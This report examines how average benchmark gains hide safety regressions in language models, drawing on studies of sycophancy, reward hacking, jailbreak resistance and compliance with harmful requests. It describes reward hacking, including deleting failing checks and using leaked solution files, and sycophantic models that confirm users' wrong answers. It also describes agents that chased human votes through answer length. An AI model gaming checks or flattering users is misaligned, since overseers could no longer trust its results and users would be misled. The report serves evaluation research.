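# Aggregate benchmark gains that mask regressions in alignment and safety evaluations

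## What an evaluation suite measures and what an average reports

To judge a change to a large language model's training, developers run the changed model and an unchanged one through the same collection of tests, which may include dozens on subjects as different as algebra and the refusal of dangerous requests. They often summarize the comparison as an average gain. An average gain can include a real decline on one of the tests. If that test concerns safety, the decline can matter more than the gains on other tests, and a reader who sees only the average will not learn of it. The methods of meta-analysis, which medical researchers and psychologists use to combine the results of many studies, can help detect and describe such differences between tests, but they can also produce a single figure that hides them.

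### Evaluations, suites and baselines

An evaluation is a test that gives a model a score on one ability or behaviour. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It calls each question or problem a test item and each attempt at an item a trial. Some items are multiple-choice questions that a short program can mark. Others call for an essay, a piece of code or a conversation, and a second language model often grades these against written criteria. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model passes.

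Many researchers call a single test a benchmark, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation" as an umbrella term that can also cover studies with human participants and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A narrower sense is more useful for discussing averages, so here an evaluation is a single test that produces one score. A suite is the set of evaluations developers use to judge a model or a training method.

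A score of 70% may be excellent on one evaluation and poor on another, so developers compare the model with a baseline. Ideally the baseline went through the same training except for the one change under study, called the training intervention, such as new training examples or a different rule for rewarding answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report such a comparison from OpenAI. They used reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For the intervention model, they replaced 5% of the usual data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The baseline received only the usual data and the same amount of computation, because a model that trains for longer may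 improve for that reason alone. The intervention model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three, with a mean change of +9.1 points across all 53. A comparison between two released versions of a product is less controlled, since the developer will have changed many things between them.

### Capability and safety

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while safety and alignment evaluations mostly measure what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. A model can have a capability without the matching propensity. For example, it may know how to instruct someone in developing a biological weapon and still refrain. Tests of mathematics, coding and science knowledge are capability evaluations.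 Developers usually list instruction following with them, although it depends partly on what a model tends to do.

This report refers repeatedly to four of the behaviours that safety and alignment evaluations cover. Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to withstand prompts designed to trick it into bypassing its safeguards, such as a forbidden request presented as role-play. Factual honesty is the tendency to assert only what the model has grounds for and to admit uncertainty about the rest. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Reward hacking is the use of a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task. The International Network's examples are removing software checks that fail and finding solution files left in the test environment.

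More mathematical ability is always better, but a propensity such as risk-taking can be best at a moderate level. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious model that takes the first option and a reckless one that takes the last both gain less on average than if they took the second. Refusing requests can also be overdone. A model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect score on a test of refusing dangerous ones. Developers can therefore add tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests.

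To average the results, developers also have to score every evaluation so that higher is better, which is why a suite will list "avoiding sycophancy" where a reader might expect "sycophancy". An unweighted mean gives equal weight to a point on mathematics and a point on avoiding sycophancy, and whether they are worth the same is a judgement about values.

It is also unclear how much safety evaluations have in common. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed, even across different labels such as reasoning and knowledge. But for safety labels such as refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative. Models that scored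 well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

Model rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias test, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, at least when Desai and colleagues used BBQ's accuracy score. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model could miss this because of prejudice or poor reasoning. The team does not take the weak correlations as proof that the tests are poorly constructed, since a concept such as bias may have several dimensions.

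Across a range of OpenAI's models, Jagadeesh and colleagues also found a mean correlation of about 0.11 between alignment evaluations, which is small but more than chance would produce. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity. Together, these results leave little reason to assume that a single training intervention will push two safety evaluations in the same direction. They don't show directly that it will push them in opposite directions, because they all compare different models.

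### Effects and their uncertainty

The effect of an intervention on an evaluation is the intervention model's score minus the baseline's score, in percentage points. If the baseline passes 61% of the items and the intervention model passes 70%, the effect is +9 points.

Some of any measured effect is luck. An evaluation contains only a fraction of the questions that its designers could have written, and a language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the questions as a random draw from an unlimited population of similar ones, so that the observed score is an estimate of the score on that population. The standard error expresses how far such an estimate typically lies from the quantity it estimates. For items that a model either passes or fails, it is

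SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the proportion of items passed and n is their number. With 164 questions and half of them right, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works out, the standard error is about 4 points.

An effect inherits the noise of both scores. For two separate samples of questions the errors combine as

SE(effect) = √( SE(intervention)² + SE(baseline)² )

so two models that each pass about half of 1,250 questions have standard errors of 1.4 points apiece, and the difference between them has a standard error of 2.

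When both models answer the same questions, as they usually do, an analyst can subtract their scores question by question. This removes some of the noise because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Related questions increase the uncertainty. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about ten passages, and on one reading-comprehension test Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Neither formula accounts for the randomness of training, which would make a second run of the same recipe produce a slightly different model.

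A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. One of Miller's fictional comparisons has an effect of −3.1 points and a standard error of 2.1, which gives an interval from −7.2 to +1.0. The interval includes zero, so the apparent decline could easily be noise.

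### From medical studies to evaluations

Meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of one question into a single estimate and examines how much the studies disagree. The statistician Karl Pearson collated data on typhoid inoculation in a similar way in 1904, and Gene Glass, who applied the method to psychotherapy with Mary Lee Smith, named it in 1976. It later spread through medicine, psychology and ecology. In medicine, each study typically provides an estimate of a treatment's effect, which is the difference between treated patients and a control group, along with a standard error. A suite of evaluations provides the same kind of data, where each evaluation corresponds to a study, the training intervention to the treatment, and the baseline to the control group. The pooled effect is a weighted average of the effects. Analysts who expect the true effects to differ usually calculate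 it with a random-effects model, which assumes that each evaluation has its own true effect.

Researchers have already applied the method to AI in a related form. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that repair software, treating each of 126 pairings of a language model with a software framework as an independent study. Agents succeeded more often on runs with fewer errors in 47 pairings, but on runs with more errors in 48. No single average could have described both groups.

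The analogy is weaker than it looks because studies of a blood-pressure drug all measure blood pressure, in different patients, while the evaluations in a suite measure different things on the same two models. A suite is closer to a single clinical trial that records many outcomes, and few doctors would average an improvement in blood pressure with damage to the liver. The developer also chooses which evaluations go into the suite, and including more coding tests gives coding more weight in the mean.

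### An invented suite

The following figures are fictional. They describe one training intervention and its baseline on eight evaluations, all scored so that higher is better.

| Evaluation | Kind | Effect (points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Capability | +12 | 2 | +8.1 to +15.9 |
| Coding | Capability | +10 | 2 | +6.1 to +13.9 |
| Science questions | Capability | +8 | 2 | +4.1 to +11.9 |
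| Instruction following | Capability | +6 | 2 | +2.1 to +9.9 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Safety | +9 | 2 | +5.1 to +12.9 |
| Factual honesty | Safety | +7 | 2 | +3.1 to +10.9 |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Safety | +4 | 2 | +0.1 to +7.9 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Safety | −8 | 2 | −11.9 to −4.1 |

The eight effects add up to +48, so their mean is +6. Seven are gains, and even the smallest has an interval that just excludes zero. The eighth is a regression, or decline from the baseline. It is four standard errors below zero, too large to be plausibly explained by chance in which questions were chosen. How bad it is in practice depends on the baseline score, which can't be determined from the effect alone. If the baseline model avoided sycophancy on 90 items in 100, the intervention model avoids it on 82, so sycophantic answers have risen from 10 to 18. From a baseline of 70, they would have risen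 from 30 to 38.

A developer could truthfully announce this result as a six-point average improvement or as an improvement on seven of eight evaluations. The mean is the expected change on an evaluation picked at random from the list. A user who asks the model to check a shaky business plan has not picked at random, so the −8 may be the relevant figure for them. When is "+6 on average" a fair summary of what the training did, and what must a developer report alongside it?

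## How gains and regressions cancel in an average

The +6 in the invented suite comes from seven gains and one loss. Each of the eight effects is an average over the questions in one evaluation, and researchers sometimes average again over several models or several ways of running the same model. Gains can cancel losses at all three levels, so a regression visible at one level may not show up at the next.

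### Items within one evaluation

Suppose that the baseline passes 70 of 100 items and the intervention model passes 72. Items that both models pass, or that both fail, contribute nothing to the difference, which leaves

net change = (items gained − items lost) / total items

where only the intervention model passes a gained item and only the baseline passes a lost one. A change of +2 points can mean two items gained and none lost. It can also mean 12 gained and 10 lost or, at the extreme, 30 gained and 28 lost. The standard error holds a clue if the analyst computed it from question-by-question differences, because every changed item adds to it. It is 1.4 points in the first case, 4.7 in the second and 7.6 in the third.

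Engineers who study model updates use the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They were concerned about negative flips before today's language models existed. In the experiments in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people worked with advice from a classifier. When an update made the classifier more accurate but introduced new errors, the team performed worse because people had to relearn when to trust the advice.

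*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem in image classifiers. It defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. Two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips and leave the accuracy unchanged. The team reduced negative flips by penalising a new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. In one experiment, this cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose by only 0.2 points.

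*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flips in updates of language models such as Llama and Phi, with more flips when the update improved the score less. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to losses of robustness, where the new model may still classify an input correctly but no longer does so reliably under attack. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) aims to prevent flips in classifiers that have to learn new categories.

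With language models, a flip can also be noise. If a model passes an item half the time both before and after an update, testing each version once will show a negative flip a quarter of the time.

### Three upgrades, 50 attempts per question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran each of 900 test items 50 times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Business customers use these models through an API and have to move to a newer one when OpenAI retires the one they use. Xu and Wu compared the models along three upgrade paths: from 5.4 to 5.5, from 5.5 to Sol, and from 5.4 directly to Sol.

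They counted an item as reliably regressed only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split of passes and failures at least this uneven if both models had the same chance of passing. They also corrected for the number of items tested, to limit false alarms. A fall from 45 passes in 50 to 30 is a drop of 30 points, with a probability of roughly one in a thousand under equal chances, and would normally count. A fall from 45 to 40 is a drop of only 10 points and would be inconclusive. They defined reliable improvement the same way in the other direction.

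To check the procedure, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 outcomes for each item, randomly reassigned them to the two models and applied the rule again. They repeated this 1,000 times for each comparison. In every comparison, the rule flagged no items in at least 95% of the repetitions, so the changes in the table are very unlikely to be sampling noise.

| Upgrade | Evaluation | Net change (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
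|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the largest gain, +7.3 points in mathematics, came with reliable regressions on 6% of the problems, though that is only six of 100. The difference between the last two columns (17 − 6 = 11) doesn't match the net change because they count each reliable change equally, whatever its size, and omit changes too small to be reliable. Comparing GPT-5.4 directly with Sol also shows both improvements and regressions on all three evaluations. The second upgrade reversed some changes from the first. In mathematics, 23% of the problems changed reliably in the first upgrade and 24% in the second,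 but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

A developer who ran each item once would have missed many of these regressions. To simulate a single run, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 attempts at random for each item and model. Only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across all nine comparisons appeared as a change from pass to failure. Another 88 changes from pass to failure occurred on items that had not reliably regressed.

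The shares would probably be lower on most tests. Xu and Wu screened eleven candidate benchmarks and chose three with many items that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, since an item that every model always passes can't show a change. None of the three is a safety evaluation.

The measured change also depends on what counts as a pass. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one, which forgives a fixed set of surface-formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Nearly all of the net decline was therefore in exact compliance with the required format. This is a failure for a company whose software parses the model's answers, but a person reading them may not notice. The loose score is also an average, so its near-zero change could include gains and losses that cancel out.

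In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had earlier looked for the same pattern in small open models, with 10 attempts at each of 2,000 exam questions. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the score rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of items improving and 12.7% deteriorating. However, when Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance alone could produce as many deteriorations. His counts of reliably changed items for a second pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, are inconsistent, with 426 in one analysis and 591 in another. Xu and Wu's evidence is considerably stronger, but Cacioli's breakdown by subject is still suggestive. Both newer models improved overall, but Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law. A customer who needed one of those subjects could not have learned this from the overall score.

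### Evaluations within a suite

At the next level, the developer's choice of evaluations helps to determine the answer. In an unweighted mean, each kind of evaluation has a weight equal to its share of the suite. With ten capability tests and two safety tests,

mean effect = (10/12) × mean capability effect + (2/12) × mean safety effect

so safety has one sixth of the weight. If capability rises by 6 points on average and safety falls by 12, the suite reports a gain of 3. Safety would have to fall five times as far as capability rose before the mean reached zero. Nobody need have decided that safety matters this little. Capability tests may simply have been easier to find.

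The invented suite is evenly split, with four evaluations of each kind, yet its mean is nearly as easy to move. For the same model, the mean would be +8 without the sycophancy evaluation, +3.2 with two more sycophancy evaluations that each also showed −8, and +7.3 with four more coding evaluations at +10. Averaging the safety evaluations separately does not solve the problem either, because their four effects average +3, which again hides the regression.

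Tasks that look different may measure the same skill, and a plain average then counts that skill more than once. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a remedy called Nash averaging. It treats evaluation as a game between a player who chooses models and a player who chooses tasks, and takes its weights from the game's equilibrium. Adding a copy of a task leaves the result unchanged. But the weights depend only on the scores, which don't measure how much harm a failure would do, so a developer who considers sycophancy more serious than a wrong answer in algebra still has to decide how much more weight to give it.

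*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that room for improvement acts as a further hidden weight. A model that already passes 95% of an evaluation can gain at most 5 points, while one that passes 40% can gain up to 60. If the baseline model already refuses dangerous requests reliably, the refusal evaluation can add almost nothing to an average gain, which will come mostly from the harder capability tests.

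*Position* (2026), a paper on claims that a model is the best in its field, argues that even a large suite often does not make these choices unimportant. Averaging more measurements reduces error when they are independent, but tasks in one benchmark tend to share data sources and design choices, and different subsets of them produce different winners. A hundred variations on a coding test would estimate coding ability very precisely but would not measure sycophancy.

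Some developers instead count wins, as in "better on seven of eight evaluations", so that one evaluation with an unusually wide range of scores can't dominate the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses a related measure, the mean win rate, which removes the influence of scale and outliers because it depends only on how models rank on each task. But when the outlier is a severe regression, its size is the most important fact, and this method discards it. If avoiding sycophancy fell by 56 points instead of 8 in the invented suite, the mean would drop from +6 to zero, but the count would still be seven of eight. A count also treats a gain of a tenth of a point as equal to a gain of 12. The count of 44 improvements in 53 that Jagadeesh and colleagues reported therefore does not show how large the declines were.

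### Models and settings

A result can also be an average over different models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model when it works as an agent and may split up its tasks or call it several times. Scaffolds change how people run a model rather than how they train it, but gains and regressions cancel in the same way. Gringras compared asking questions directly with using three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic. Map-reduce has the model break a question into parts, answer each separately and combine the answers.

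The study tested six models from six developers on four benchmarks. These measured social bias (BBQ), truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 responses. The October 2026 revision uses only 60,112 of them, mainly because another version of Google's Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions intended for Gemini 3 Pro. This left five models on that benchmark.

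In the sycophancy test, a user states opinions or political leanings and then asks a question on which the model can agree or disagree. An earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave average improvements of 2.1 to 2.5 points for the three scaffolds. The revision gives +0.3 for ReAct, +2.1 for the multi-agent scaffold and +0.4 for map-reduce, and only the multi-agent gain is statistically significant. But under map-reduce, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% non-sycophantic answers to 32.2%, a loss of 16.8 points, while Meta's Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. Both changes are the same in the two versions. The other three models moved by between −4.2 and +3.3 points.

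The average change of +0.4 points is a poor guide to how individual models changed, and its sign depends on which models Gringras included. Without Opus the mean change would be about +4.8 points, and without Llama 4 about −4.1. Changes in individual answers also nearly cancelled. Across the five models, map-reduce made 336 sycophantic answers non-sycophantic and 330 non-sycophantic answers sycophantic. Gringras ran each question once per setting, so some of these flips may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain shifts of 17 points for Opus and 19 for Llama 4 on about 500 questions.

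A formal test of the average can also miss a regression, as it did with the multi-agent scaffold. The scaffold's average effect across all models and benchmarks was −0.8 points, within the ±2 points that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. On BBQ, however, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contains the answer, while it rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the correct response is that the answer can't be determined from the passage. A critic instructed to look for bias may have made the models too reluctant to answer.

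The format of a question can matter as much as the scaffold. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in two forms, with answer options and without. These are the differences in score, open-ended minus multiple-choice:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
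| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The least sycophantic of the five models was GPT-5.2 when the questions had answer options and Opus 4.6 when they did not. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine changes in behaviour with changes in scoring. They therefore don't show that removing the options makes models safer. The earlier post had put the BBQ gap at 16.2 points, more than three times the revised figure.

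Format probably explains part of the scaffold results as well. Map-reduce lowered the average across the four benchmarks by 7.3 points, and it usually failed to pass the answer options on to the calls that worked on parts of a question. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered none. The experiment did not include sycophancy, so it can't explain why Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions on sycophancy.

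Such disagreement raises doubts about whether a single safety score is useful. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects stable differences between the models rather than the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. A value of 1 would mean that the models kept their relative positions whatever the tests, and 0 would mean that the composite gave no information about stable differences between them. The earlier post gave an estimate of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that no composite index achieved non-zero reliability. The revised estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

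Neither interval supports the post's conclusion. An estimate of zero with an upper limit of 0.752 is compatible with both a useless composite and a fairly good one. The interval is wide because only five models had complete data in the revised analysis, a very small sample for estimating how much models differ. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included, and rises to 0.58 without sycophancy. A composite built from other evaluations might do better still. Gringras now claims only that the data can't justify using a single score to decide whether to release a model.

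Higher reliability would not stop gains and regressions from cancelling. A composite could rank models in the same order every time they were tested, and a model's score could still rise after an update that made it much more sycophantic.

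## Training that improves some safety behaviours and worsens others

In the invented suite, one intervention makes a model better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at avoiding sycophancy. Researchers have found many real results like this. In some experiments, one model improved on one safety evaluation and declined on another. In others, the same training made one model safer and another less safe, or had opposite effects in two languages. Most of the studies report how often models misbehave, so an increase in the tables below means a decline in safety.

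### Consistency training and four induced faults

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to different versions of a prompt, or across repeated attempts at the same prompt. The model trains on its own outputs, so nobody has to write correct answers. Related techniques are common in commercial training. For example, for Llama models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, developers had a model produce several answers and kept the best ones for further training.

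Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults. Reward-hacking models, for instance, wrote code that fits only the known test cases. Sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice. The fourth fault was reliance on spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance. Africa and Mani then applied a consistency method and measured how much the rate of the fault changed. These are the mean changes, in percentage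 points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters:

| Method | What the model learns to match | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The answer it considers most probable | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The answer a separate ranking model prefers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
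| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Its answer with its own grade attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Bias-augmented | Its answer to the same prompt without a biasing cue | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation | Its internal activity without the cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking fell by an average of 9.1 points across the first five methods, while sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2. The two methods that remove a biasing cue, such as a user's wrong answer, had larger effects. Activation consistency cut reward hacking by 55.2 points and raised sycophancy by 18.8. Despite the rise in sycophancy, its four results average to an improvement of 11 points.

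Results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so Africa and Mani relied mainly on counting the runs in which each behaviour rose or fell. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160, but sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174. Reliance on spurious correlations fell in 86 of 173, about what would be expected by chance.

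Each model had one induced fault, so each column describes different models, and the table doesn't show that any single model hacked less and flattered more. Results on StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, come closer to showing a trade-off within individual models. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Most of the models that improved on their own fault must therefore have become more helpful with harmful requests.

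The largest falls in reward hacking may partly reflect a loss of capability, since a less capable model may also hack less. In one of the paper's tables, models trained with the two cue-removing methods score 26% and 28% on MMLU, an exam on which guessing scores 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. However, the paper's capability tables are hard to reconcile with one another, so the extent of the loss is unclear.

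### Why the faults moved in different directions

Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. This could change behaviour if high-scoring answers are more or less aligned than the rest. Africa and Mani express the relationship as

η(s) = probability that an answer with score s is misaligned

Choosing the best of several candidates increases misalignment if η rises with the score, and adding more candidates never makes that increase smaller. Selection reduces misalignment if η falls with the score, and should make little difference if η is flat.

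The measured curves were mostly flat, with less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. A large effect also did not require selecting among candidates. In one model, self-rewarding with a single candidate reduced reward hacking by 22 points, while eight candidates produced no change.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a distribution shift. The training answers differ overall in style and content from those the model would normally give, and fine-tuning pulls the model towards them whichever candidate is selected. To test this, they trained models on their own most likely answers, without any scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, similar to the average for the consistency methods, but sycophancy barely changed (−0.7). The shift alone may therefore explain much of the fall in reward hacking, while selecting or revising answers adds to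 sycophancy. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because only the multi-view method led to significantly more sycophancy than this control, and most of the methods also sampled answers more randomly than the control did.

Reward hacking also varied more than sycophancy. It ranged from guessing test cases to repeating a question to inflate a count, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. Training for agreement may remove behaviours that vary between attempts and reinforce those that recur.

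If so, the result should depend on how well established a behaviour is in a model before training. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed (−0.2) in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work by Irpan and colleagues found that activation consistency reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. Those models mostly gave sound answers to neutral prompts, so consistency spread good behaviour. Model size matters too. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose every time, by 23 points on average, perhaps because larger models exploit loopholes more coherently. These runs used only one random seed, but they are a reason not to treat "reduces reward hacking" as a fixed property of the method.

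### Ordinary training and harmful requests

Training can affect safety even when its content has nothing to do with safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They used the English originals or translations into one of eight other languages, repeated each combination with three random seeds, and evaluated 357 models in all. Their safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, which they put to each model in English and in the language of its training. The table gives the percentage of requests with which three of the models complied before and after training:

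| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
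| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | same test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After training in Hindi, the Llama model complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. Under a gentler training setting, compliance in Hindi rose slightly instead, to 25.3%. The larger Gemma 3 4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages, but its Portuguese-trained version complied with four times as many in Portuguese as the original model had.

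Changes in general capability did not reliably predict these changes in safety. Hawkins and colleagues compared the safety changes with scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU. Harmful compliance tended to rise with capability in Gemma 3 1B, but it rose as capability fell in Llama 3.2 1B. A developer who checked only TinyMMLU scores would not have known whether safety had improved or worsened. Qwen3 0.6B also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that its apparent gain in safety was partly a loss of usefulness.

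Hawkins and colleagues looked for a mechanism by comparing each model's internal activity on 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts. The average difference defines a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, and they measured how far fine-tuning displaced it. Small displacements went with more harmful compliance in both Llama models and with more refusal in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern. These are correlations across nine training languages, and they don't explain why the model families differ. Translation errors add uncertainty, especially for Irish, where native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the training examples inaccurate. The main experiments stop at 4 billion parameters, but in a smaller check on models with 8 and 14 billion, harmful compliance also increased for Llama and decreased for Qwen.

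Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, also found mixed safety results when safety was not a goal. They gave ten AI agents, run by models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, up to six days each to turn the same base model into a useful assistant. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to be a helpful assistant. The agents chose their own data and methods and knew that people would compare the results. Their instructions did not mention safety.

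On StrongREJECT, rescaled to run from 0 to 100 with higher scores being worse, the base model scored 16.9. The models trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, while the other seven scored 12.2 or lower. The models trained by Grok and Muse Spark refused 63% and 64% of the harmful requests, slightly more than the base model's 61%, but still scored worse because the base model's answers were seldom useful when it didn't refuse. The score depends on both how often a model complies and how useful its answers are, so training that makes a model more competent can raise the score even if the model refuses as often as before.

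### Learning from approval

In a second stage, each agent received 213 to 276 human comparisons of its model's answers with a rival's, and had three more days to improve its model. With ratings adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, eight of the ten models narrowed the gap with an assistant that NVIDIA had trained from the same base model.

Some of their safety scores improved and others worsened, sometimes within one model. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, and its score on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure to lie, improved from 63.0 to 79.3. But its score for harmful help on StrongREJECT rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved on StrongREJECT, from 12.2 to 1.2, but its risk score rose by more than 5 points on FORTRESS, which also uses dangerous prompts. The model trained by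 MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from 84.7 to 56.5 on the bias test BBQ because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one.

Human votes contain little information about most of these behaviours. People preferred longer answers, and one agent concluded that length was the only way to influence the votes. Agents also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals, which could weaken necessary ones. Necessary refusals did not weaken in the DeepSeek-trained model, whose new system prompt told it never to refuse a harmless request. Huang and colleagues ran each agent only once, and the second stage added training time and other data as well as votes, so the experiment can't show that learning from votes caused any particular change.

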